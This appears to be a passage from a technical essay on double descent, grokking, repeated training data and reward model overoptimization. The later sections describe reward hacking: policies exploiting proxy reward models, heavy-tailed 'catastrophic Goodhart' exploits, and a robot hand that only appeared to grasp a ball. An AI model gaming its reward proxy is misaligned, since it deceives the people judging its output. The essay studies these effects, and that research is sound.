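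*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the double descent peak back to work by Opper, about three decades before Belkin's paper. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020), Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues list related results going back to 1979, including a 1991 analysis of linear regression that LeCun co-wrote.

### The peak in linear regression

Suppose there are n = 100 training examples, each with p features drawn independently from a bell curve. The target is a weighted sum of the features plus noise, and the noise and each feature have variance one. Least squares picks the weights with the lowest squared error on the examples. When p is larger than 100, many sets of weights fit the examples exactly, and we take the one with the smallest weights overall, which is the one gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

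The noise does the most damage in directions where the examples hardly vary. If a feature is only ever about 0.1 in size, fitting a noise of 1 takes a weight of 10, and that weight does harm on a new example where the feature is larger. In general, a direction in which the data have singular value γ adds 1/γ² to the error. When p is close to n, some singular values are almost certain to be tiny. A standard result about random matrices gives the average total:

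variance = p/(n − p − 1) when p < n − 1

variance = n/(p − n − 1) when p > n + 1

Between these ranges, the average is infinite. Above the threshold there is also a bias. The examples cover only n of the p directions, and the smallest solution puts no weight on the others, so it misses part of the true weights β:

bias = ‖β‖²(1 − n/p)

Both terms follow from a formula that Nakkiran and colleagues prove for regression with a penalty on large weights, if the penalty shrinks to zero. With ‖β‖ = 1, they come to:

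| Features | Variance | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |

(The noise in each new example adds another 1 to every row.) With 50 features, there are two examples for every weight, so much of the noise averages out. With 98, the model can fit nearly all the noise, but there is almost no flexibility in how the weights do so. With 200, it fits the noise exactly but can spread the fit over many small weights.

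This example shows why there is a peak, but it doesn't show that large models are better. The true relation uses every feature, so each row is a different problem, and the model with 200 features does worse than the one with 50.

The same formulas show that more data can make the model worse. With the number of features fixed at 100, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 98 raises the sum from 1.52 to about 98, because the added examples bring the model to the threshold. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this version of the peak.

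### Deep networks

Later in 2019, Nakkiran, Kaplun and others found the peak in modern deep networks. It appeared when they enlarged the network, and also when they trained a network of fixed size for longer, since a network fits more of its training data as training continues. Error on new data could fall, rise and fall again within a single training run. They also found cases where more training data made a network worse. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the effect with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes, with 15% of the labels deliberately made wrong.

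According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), the 2019 experiments showed double descent most clearly when the researchers had added label noise (wrong labels), and less clearly when they stopped training early. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found that label noise raised the peak and moved it toward larger models, and that some combinations of network and task had no peak at all. These findings roughly match the regression example, where variance is proportional to the noise, so there would be no peak with perfectly clean targets.

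### Tuning the penalty and recounting the parameters

Engineers rarely train without any regularization, and Nakkiran and colleagues asked what happens to the peak when they choose its strength well. They used ridge regression, which minimizes

‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

where X holds the examples and y the targets. The penalty stops the weights from growing large in directions where the data hardly vary, because a singular value γ now contributes γ²/(γ² + λ)² instead of 1/γ². For noise with variance σ², the best penalty is

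λ = pσ²/‖β‖²

In the example this is p. A large-sample approximation then puts the sum of variance and bias at about 0.41, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.78 for the four rows of the table. The peak of 100 is gone, and the sum now rises slowly because the same total weight is spread over more features and is harder to estimate.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, with the best penalty, more examples never increase the expected error in this setting. A penalty above the best value also prevents a peak in the curve. When they held the problem constant and varied only the size of the model, larger models were never worse. Tuned penalties had the same effect in experiments with convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier. But the proofs assume features that vary equally in every direction. For one artificial distribution with uneven noise, more data increased the error even with the best penalty.

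*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) instead examined the horizontal axis of Belkin's plots. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort examples into groups called leaves. Belkin's group enlarged a single tree until it fitted the training data. More leaves could not improve that fit, so they then added parameters by averaging more and more trees. The second descent began exactly where they switched. When Curth and colleagues varied the two quantities separately, adding leaves produced an ordinary error curve with at most one rise, while adding trees only lowered the error. They could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

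Linear regression has a similar switch, though it is harder to see. Belkin's experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Up to 10,000 features, each new feature gives least squares another number to fit. Curth and colleagues proved that beyond this point, the smallest least-squares solution is the same as the one found by first compressing the features into 10,000 directions without using the labels, then fitting one number for each direction. Extra features improve the directions, but least squares still fits only 10,000 numbers.

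They also proposed a better count. All the models in question predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights s₁ to sₙ that depend on the new input. The effective number of parameters is

n × average of (s₁² + … + sₙ²)

over new inputs. For a model that averages the k nearest examples, each weight is 1/k and the count is n/k. Plotted against this number, Belkin's curves for trees and regression turned back into ordinary U shapes.

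That result follows partly from how the measure is defined. With noise of variance one, the sum of squared weights is the variance of the prediction, so the effective numbers in the regression example (102, 9,800, 10,000 and 101) are 100 times the variance. Error that comes mostly from variance must therefore rise with the effective number. The recount removes the conflict with the textbooks, but someone who enlarges a model with no penalty will still hit the peak in test error. Curth and colleagues left deep networks for later work, so their explanation doesn't cover the setting that made double descent famous.

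### Do these effects appear in real applications?

Two of the same researchers, Jeffares and van der Schaar, went further in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, arguing that double descent, grokking and lottery tickets get far more attention than their practical importance justifies. By June 2025, the three papers that introduced them had 7,272 citations between them, and 389 papers at three major conferences in 2024 mentioned at least one. Yet the scaling studies by Kaplan and Hoffmann show no second descent in language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that this is because engineers already regularize through an explicit penalty, early stopping or the noise in training.

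Grokking is a long delay between memorizing and generalizing. Power and others described it in 2022 in networks trained on small algorithmic problems, such as tables of arithmetic results. A network reached 100% accuracy on its training examples early but did badly on new ones until, after much more training, it suddenly improved. An engineer who stopped training at the usual point would have missed the improvement. But according to Jeffares and van der Schaar, the delay shrinks as the dataset grows, and attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed. Researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by starting training with greatly enlarged weights. This fits one proposed explanation, in which the network first fits its examples with features that barely change and learns useful ones only later. The improvement also looks more sudden when researchers plot accuracy,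 since the loss often changes more gradually.

The lottery ticket hypothesis seemed more useful. Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019 that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller one that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone, for no longer than the original. Later experiments and proofs support this. Finding the small network in advance would avoid most of the computation used in training, but the known method starts by training the large network, then removes the least important weights, resets the rest to their starting values and trains again. Jeffares and van der Schaar report that years of work have not produced a practical way to find the tickets before training, and that current hardware might not run such sparse networks much faster anyway. Frankle has since said, "I really don't think people should be working on lottery tickets".

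Jeffares and van der Schaar think researchers should keep studying these subjects, but they object to explanations that fit one curve and predict nothing else. As a parody, they rounded the weights of some networks, counted how many were prime numbers, and showed that the count tracked both double descent and grokking, a real pattern with no practical use. They think an odd effect is valuable when it tests a belief that engineers rely on, such as the U-shaped curve. An engineer who trusts that curve and sees a model start to overfit will conclude that a larger one would waste money. If the error can fall again as the model grows, that conclusion may be wrong. They also credit grokking with revealing a numerical instability in the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, and lottery tickets with influencing later ways of shrinking and fine-tuning models.

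They consider the objection that nobody can predict which research will prove useful. They answer that an imperfect prediction is better than a random guess, and that funding bodies depend on such predictions.

### A small share of repeated text

Their argument about double descent is strongest for models that see mostly fresh data. Repeated text is a harder test, because a model can memorize what it sees many times. Web text often contains copies that filters miss, and developers sometimes repeat their best sources on purpose.

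In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on 100 billion tokens each. In one set of runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a pool of text that the model saw repeatedly. Repeating a large pool a few times did little harm, as did repeating a tiny pool thousands of times, but numbers of repeats between these extremes did surprisingly large harm. A model with 800 million parameters that saw 0.1% of the data 100 times did only about as well as a model half its size.

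They explained this with some rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a model half as large has about 2.2, and text that a model has memorized has a loss of zero. If the larger model uses half its capacity to memorize the repeated tenth, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

which is slightly below 2.0. Training therefore favors memorizing, even though the model gets worse on everything else. With too few repeats, the model can't memorize the pool. With a very small pool, memorizing takes little capacity.

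Repeated data harmed some abilities more than the loss on general text showed. When 3% of the tokens were repeats, the worst setting cut the models' effective size by at most 15%, measured by loss on general text. Measured by a copying test, in which the model read the same paragraph eleven times, it cut their effective size by up to a factor of three. The repeats also damaged induction heads, parts of the network that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

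Hernandez and colleagues call this double descent and cite the papers by Belkin and Nakkiran. The name fits because, when 90% of the tokens were repeats, the loss on new text fell, rose and fell again during training. The harm peaked where the loss on the repeated text approached zero, much as test loss peaks at an interpolation threshold. They suggested using this near-zero loss to detect harmful repetition. They started from a practical worry about duplicates and took the observed pattern from the earlier work, but their arithmetic about capacity doesn't use the variance formulas. They also didn't test weight decay or early stopping, which are the most likely to shrink the peak.

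Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with the amount of text matched to each model's size. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, again with 10% of the tokens coming from a repeated pool. The peak was still there. At the worst number of repeats, loss was 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a model trained without repeats. Because loss falls slowly as computation increases, closing even a small gap takes a lot more computation. The largest model only reached the loss that a run without repeats would have reached with 67% of the computation. For the smallest, the figure was 81%.

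Larger models reached their worst point with fewer repeats of a larger pool. The fitted rule was

worst number of repeats = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ · N^−0.96

where N is the number of parameters. That gives about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and 150 for the largest. It can't hold indefinitely, since at about 60 billion parameters it gives a single repeat, which is no repetition at all. Chudnovsky and colleagues accordingly treat it as a trend and not as a forecast for very large models.

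They then looked for the same peak in linear regression. In their version, the model sees only some of the features that determine the target, so the hidden ones act as noise. There are some unique examples and a block of others that each appear r times. If C_u and C_d are the matrices XᵀX for the unique and repeated examples, and β_out holds the true weights of the hidden features, then

test error = ‖β_out‖² · [1 + tr(A⁻¹(C_u + r²C_d)A⁻¹)], where A = C_u + rC_d

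With r = 1, the trace is the ordinary variance. The r² term is important because r copies of one example all carry the same noise, so the variance of their total effect on a weight grows as r², whereas the noise from r different examples partly cancels and the variance grows as r. In simulations with a fixed share of repeated examples, the damage was again worst at an intermediate number of repeats, and models with more features reached their worst point with a larger pool.

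Chudnovsky and colleagues draw on double-descent theory and place this calculation in that literature. But Hernandez's group had reported the peak four years earlier, so the calculation explains a known result. It shows that such a peak can occur without anything peculiar to language models. The size of the damage is less certain, because Chudnovsky and colleagues trained each configuration once, with weight decay fixed at 0.01, a tenth of the usual value. Double descent is mainly a problem of weak regularization, so tuning the weight decay might have reduced the loss, but neither group tried this.

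### Much stronger weight decay for scarce data

Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work by Muennighoff and others, which found that about four passes through an entire dataset were nearly as good as fresh text. With more passes, the gap widens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compared repeated training with what Chinchilla's formula predicts for the same amount of fresh text. The shortfall grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was worse for larger models and smaller datasets.

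Developers may have to accept such repeats. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) cites estimates that the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by 3%. The researchers asked how to train the best model on a fixed 200 million tokens with unlimited computation. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a setting that many developers copied from GPT-3, adding passes over the data or adding parameters improved the model at first, then made it worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the learning rate and number of passes tuned for each.

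They then tuned weight decay as well:

| Parameters | Passes through the data | Best weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

The largest weight decay values are about thirty times the usual one. With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss, even for a model 140 times larger than Chinchilla's rule recommends for so little text. The loss followed a power law toward a limit of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained with ordinary weight decay. Weight decay had to be tuned separately for each size, because larger models were not always better when all four used the smallest model's value of 0.8.

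This looks like the result that Nakkiran and colleagues proved for regression in 2020, and the resemblance goes beyond the missing rise. Ridge regression adds up the error over all n examples, whereas language-model training averages it, so the comparable penalty is

λ/n = (p/n) · σ²/‖β‖²

If σ² and ‖β‖² stay the same, the best penalty doubles when the model doubles in size, halves when the amount of data doubles, and stays constant when both grow in proportion. Kim and colleagues found that the best weight decay rose with model size, fell with the amount of text, and stayed around 0.8 when the ratio of parameters to tokens was fixed.

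The match could be partly luck. The best weight decay didn't change between 600 million and 1.4 billion parameters, but Kim and colleagues only tried powers of two. AdamW's weight decay also does more than a ridge penalty. At the same learning rate, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 3.2 would eventually make each step more than five times larger relative to the weights. And with ordinary weight decay, they saw the error rise but not fall again, so they may have fixed plain overfitting.

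The paper cites Nakkiran's theorem as agreeing with its result, not as the reason for trying a larger penalty. The researchers found the values by changing one setting at a time until no change helped. The paper also notes that its methods mirror those engineers used when all datasets were small. The theory was available five years earlier and could have guided the search, but the paper gives no sign that it did.

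Their other large gain came from averaging the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text. With enough computation, two models of 300 million parameters did better than one of 600 million. Averaging worked best when each model had half the weight decay and twice the passes over the text that suited a single model, so that each overfitted a little more. This resembles Belkin's trees, where each tree fitted its training data exactly and averaging reduced the error. Kim and colleagues extrapolated to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size and estimated a loss of 3.17. Ordinary training would need about five times as much text to match that. The five models of 1.4 billion parameters that they trained matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text.

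These experiments are small, and weight decay didn't help in continued training of an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Later work has kept the idea but replaced the search with extrapolation from small runs. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier recipes with fixed weight decay can make the loss rise as the computing budget grows. The paper fits power laws for the best settings on small runs and extends them to budgets up to 12 times larger. On 100 million tokens, this lowered the loss by more than 0.15 compared with earlier recipes.

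## Overoptimization of reward models: the measured law and its theory

Training a language model with rewards can lead to a problem much like overfitting. A reward model learns from a limited number of human choices, so its score, called the proxy reward, only approximates people's true preference, called the gold reward. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy reward so high that the gold reward stops rising or starts to fall, so the answers can get worse while their scores keep rising. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

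### How far a model has moved

Researchers call a language model a policy when they train it with rewards. A policy gives each possible answer y to a prompt a probability π(y). The reference policy, π₀, is the model before anyone optimizes it against the reward model. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. If the new policy keeps only half of the old answers and doubles the probability of each, the KL divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

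The simplest way to optimize a reward is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. No weights change, but high-scoring answers become more likely, so the procedure amounts to a new policy. To find its KL divergence, rank all possible answers by score from 0 to 1, so that the rank u of a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, and

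KL = ∫₀¹ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Answers, n | log n | KL (nats) | √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.77 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model can give just two answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-n sampling can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice among the n samples, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but not for one-word replies.

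### The experiments with a gold model

Measuring overoptimization with people would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

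One of their test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. Single prompts are erratic, and with 30,000 samples the gold score for this one was back up to 0.55. Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward followed a smooth curve. Writing d for √KL and counting the reference policy's average reward as zero, Gao and colleagues found

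best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. In both cases the reward rises and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks:

| Method | Peak at d = | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n sampling | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(a/b − 1) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |

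(A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the highest gold score for best-of-n sampling, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

For example, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling. The gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, it falls only to 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take a d of 5, or 25 nats, and about 200 billion samples, so best-of-n sampling becomes impractical long before that point. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps.

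Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then ran a new experiment with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, although the extra samples increased d by only 30%. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several and keeping the one that extrapolated best. That formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope goes to infinity as d approaches zero.

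### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards. For best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit every size with the same a, with only b shrinking as the proxy grew.

More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. Proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. Above the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster. The threshold was about the same for all sizes. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so it may be specific to this setup.

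A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and had less to gain. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method doesn't suit the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

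Engineers often subtract a KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so that training maximizes

proxy reward − β · KL

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy near the reference policy, where the proxy should be reliable. In these experiments it acted much like early stopping. The penalized policy settled at a smaller KL divergence, and it had a higher proxy reward but the same gold reward as an unpenalized policy at that divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

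They also used the law to estimate the value of collecting fresh comparisons. Suppose developers train a new proxy k times during a run, and the policy moves a distance d/k each time. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the total is

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

At the distance where the gold reward would peak with a single proxy, four rounds would give about 2.4 times as much gold reward. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the formula has to fail when the number of rounds, k, is large, because each step would then be too short for the law to apply.

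### Noise and unfamiliar answers

Part of the shortfall comes from random error. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then also selects for lucky noise. For an answer whose proxy score is x above average, the expected gold reward is above average by

x · Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, half of the apparent gain is real. But the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does, so the noise can't produce a peak. Gao and colleagues linked this kind of noise to the constant a.

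Gao and colleagues attributed the fall, and most of b, to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length even after it has stopped helping. This fits the finding that b shrinks as proxies get larger, if larger proxies score unfamiliar answers more reliably. However, they proposed this interpretation after seeing the curves, and they can't calculate b from it.

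Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise to a peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy whose scores are always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so best-of-n sampling does no harm. The same paper cites work by Khalaf and others in which the true reward can also fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimization favors.

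### A ceiling on the gain

Theory does explain why √KL is the natural measure of distance. Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's answers follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any function f of the answer, a standard inequality gives

average of f under the new policy ≤ K + log(average of e^f under the reference policy)

where K is the KL divergence. Take f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward and t is any positive number. For a bell curve the last term is then t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

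gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which leaves

gain ≤ σ√(2K)

Doubling the largest possible gain therefore takes four times the KL divergence. Best-of-n sampling comes close to this limit. With 16 samples, the limit is 1.92σ, and the best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77σ above the mean. With 1,000 samples, the figures are 3.44σ and 3.24σ.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound for all rewards whose extreme values are no more common than in a bell curve. The bound applies to every training method.

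The bound keeps rising with K, so it can't explain why the gold reward falls. Mroueh derived a second one for reinforcement learning by assuming that the proxy overestimates the gold reward more and more as the policy moves away. It has the form

gold gain ≤ σ√(2K) − δK′

where δ measures how quickly the overestimate grows and K′ is the divergence of the policy that would be best for the gold reward. If K and K′ are about equal, the right-hand side is d(σ√2 − δd), which has the same form as Gao's law for best-of-n sampling. The match is less impressive than it looks. Gao and colleagues found a different formula for reinforcement learning, the method this bound covers. For best-of-n sampling, Mroueh assumed that the proxy's error never exceeds a fixed size, and the resulting bound doesn't fall at all. The fall in the reinforcement learning bound comes directly from the assumption that the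 proxy gets worse with distance, and the theory doesn't explain why it should.

### How much preference data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model. In the model, each answer in a large pool has an independent gold reward drawn from a bell curve, and a fraction p of the answers suit a given prompt. The policy learns about the rewards only from M comparisons between pairs of answers.

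M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The policy knows nothing about the rest, so it can't do better on average than by picking the best of the ones it has information about. A calculation like the one for K limits that gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The policy also can't exceed the ceiling set by its KL divergence, so

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

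Aouad and colleagues showed that a policy can come close to this limit. They took about √(2M) answers and compared every pair, which uses all M comparisons and ranks the whole group. Choosing the best suitable answer then gives a gain of about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when K and the amount of data are both large. Because log √M is half of log M, this gain is below the limit by a factor of at most about √2.

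Under this law, extra comparisons raise the data ceiling only slowly. If every answer suits every prompt (p = 1), the ceiling is 3.77σ for 600 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000, an increase of 37% for 500 times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. It compared answers to 1,000 prompts, 300 pairs for each, to give 300,000 comparisons in all. They trained proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any number of samples and fitted it with a + b·f(M) for four choices of f. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit:

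| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

In the noisy runs, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's exact preference. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence that √(log M) fits better than log M is weaker. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two curves differ by at most about 4% of the total rise after rescaling. √(log M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies, which were trained on exact labels, but not for the smallest.

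The law held even though the gold rewards did not quite follow a bell curve. It also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n sampling with a calculation that reweights the sampled answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning without training a policy.

### A budget that grows with the logarithm of the data

Under this theory, the KL budget should grow with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization for no gain. A common recipe fixes this budget, whereas the rule would tie it to the amount of data. Doubling the number of comparisons adds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the budget. For best-of-n sampling, where the KL divergence K is about log n − 1, that justifies about twice as many samples. The achievable version of the law, which has √M in place of M, allows only about 1.4 times as many.

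A developer can't calculate the best budget from either version, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. They would have to find it by experiment once and could then adjust it as more data arrived. The published fits don't test this adjustment, because they concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs.

The theory also doesn't support the warning against a larger budget, because its formula levels off at log(pM) but never falls. To calculate the achievable gain, Aouad and colleagues assumed a proxy that makes the best possible use of the comparisons. A larger budget can't, on average, hurt a policy that maximizes such a proxy. Real reward models are less reliable, and the measured fall must come from errors that the theory leaves out.

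A related model does include harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, proved that a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe when it maximizes a proxy that contains too little information about the true reward. Some proxy with the same limited information still helps an agent whose capabilities are constrained enough. *Whether or Where?* (2026) estimates from data how many samples it takes to cause harm. It checks how true quality changes among the answers the proxy ranks highest, which requires answers whose quality is already known.

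### When a KL penalty gives no protection

The square-root bound depends on extreme rewards being very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied what happens when extreme rewards are more common in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They wrote the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error and assumed the error is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

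For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A policy that produces them once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy reward by about 1.5 but moves only 0.013 nats from the reference policy. If the errors followed a bell curve with the same spread, a policy that moved this far could raise the average error by at most 0.14. With the original distribution, a policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers raises the average by about 15 and moves only 0.0003 nats.

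The gold reward hardly changes in either case, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. A KL penalty can't prevent this, since the policy barely moves. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed error there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. They called this catastrophic Goodhart. Training won't necessarily find such a policy, and a bounded reward rules the problem out. But bounding the reward of a stock-trading agent, for example, can remove its incentive to avoid huge losses.

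Best-of-n sampling is safer here because it makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, so a one-in-a-billion answer stays rare. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, though one of the tests was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that gave the highest-scoring one they found in 1% of its answers would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats but raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A more powerful search might find worse cases.

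Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, weakening the KL penalty makes the gold reward grow without limit, which does not match Gao's results. Since the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, they concluded that the error in Gao's experiments probably depended on the gold reward. Optimization would then favor answers with flaws that raise the proxy reward. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

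### The same curve without a reward model

Developers can also train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for a reward r is proportional to π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

so the policy contains its own reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to adjust the policy until the preferred answer in each pair has the higher implied reward. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, differ from it in their loss functions.

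Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts with all three methods. As the gold reward, they used the model's win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its summary to one written by a person. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Many runs did best after only a quarter of the training data. The win rates of the smallest models began to fall almost at once, while that of the largest model trained with IPO fell little or not at all.

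Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but the formula for best-of-n sampling fitted about equally well. The peak therefore seems more general than either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues traced the decline to the training loss, which doesn't limit how much probability a policy gives to answers missing from the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain only two comparisons. A beats B in one, and B beats A in the other. The loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy that gives each of them 50% therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on C, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so training can move probability to unjudged ones. All three methods did this in a small artificial example.

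### Gold models are not people

The evidence for these laws comes from experiments that used a model in place of human judges. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says human evaluation is too expensive and slow to track a training run, so it uses GPT-4o instead. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences for later work.

Measuring against a gold model also misses part of the problem. In Gao's experiments, the gold model and the proxies had the same basic design and may have shared mistakes that human judges would notice. The gold model's choices were also correct by definition, so the measured curves leave out cases where people choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so.

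Gao and colleagues also warned that their laws might fail once a policy can deliberately manipulate the proxy. They thought their GPT-3 models were too weak to do this. Today's models are far more capable, so a limit on optimization extrapolated from those curves may not be safe for them.

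## What reward overoptimization changed in training

Developers were limiting reward optimization before anyone had fitted a law to its effects. In 2019, Ziegler and others at OpenAI subtracted a KL penalty from a learned reward to keep the language model close to its starting point. In 2020, Stiennon and others reported that as they optimized harder against a reward model for summaries, people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues presented their 2022 work as a careful measurement of an effect that others had often seen.

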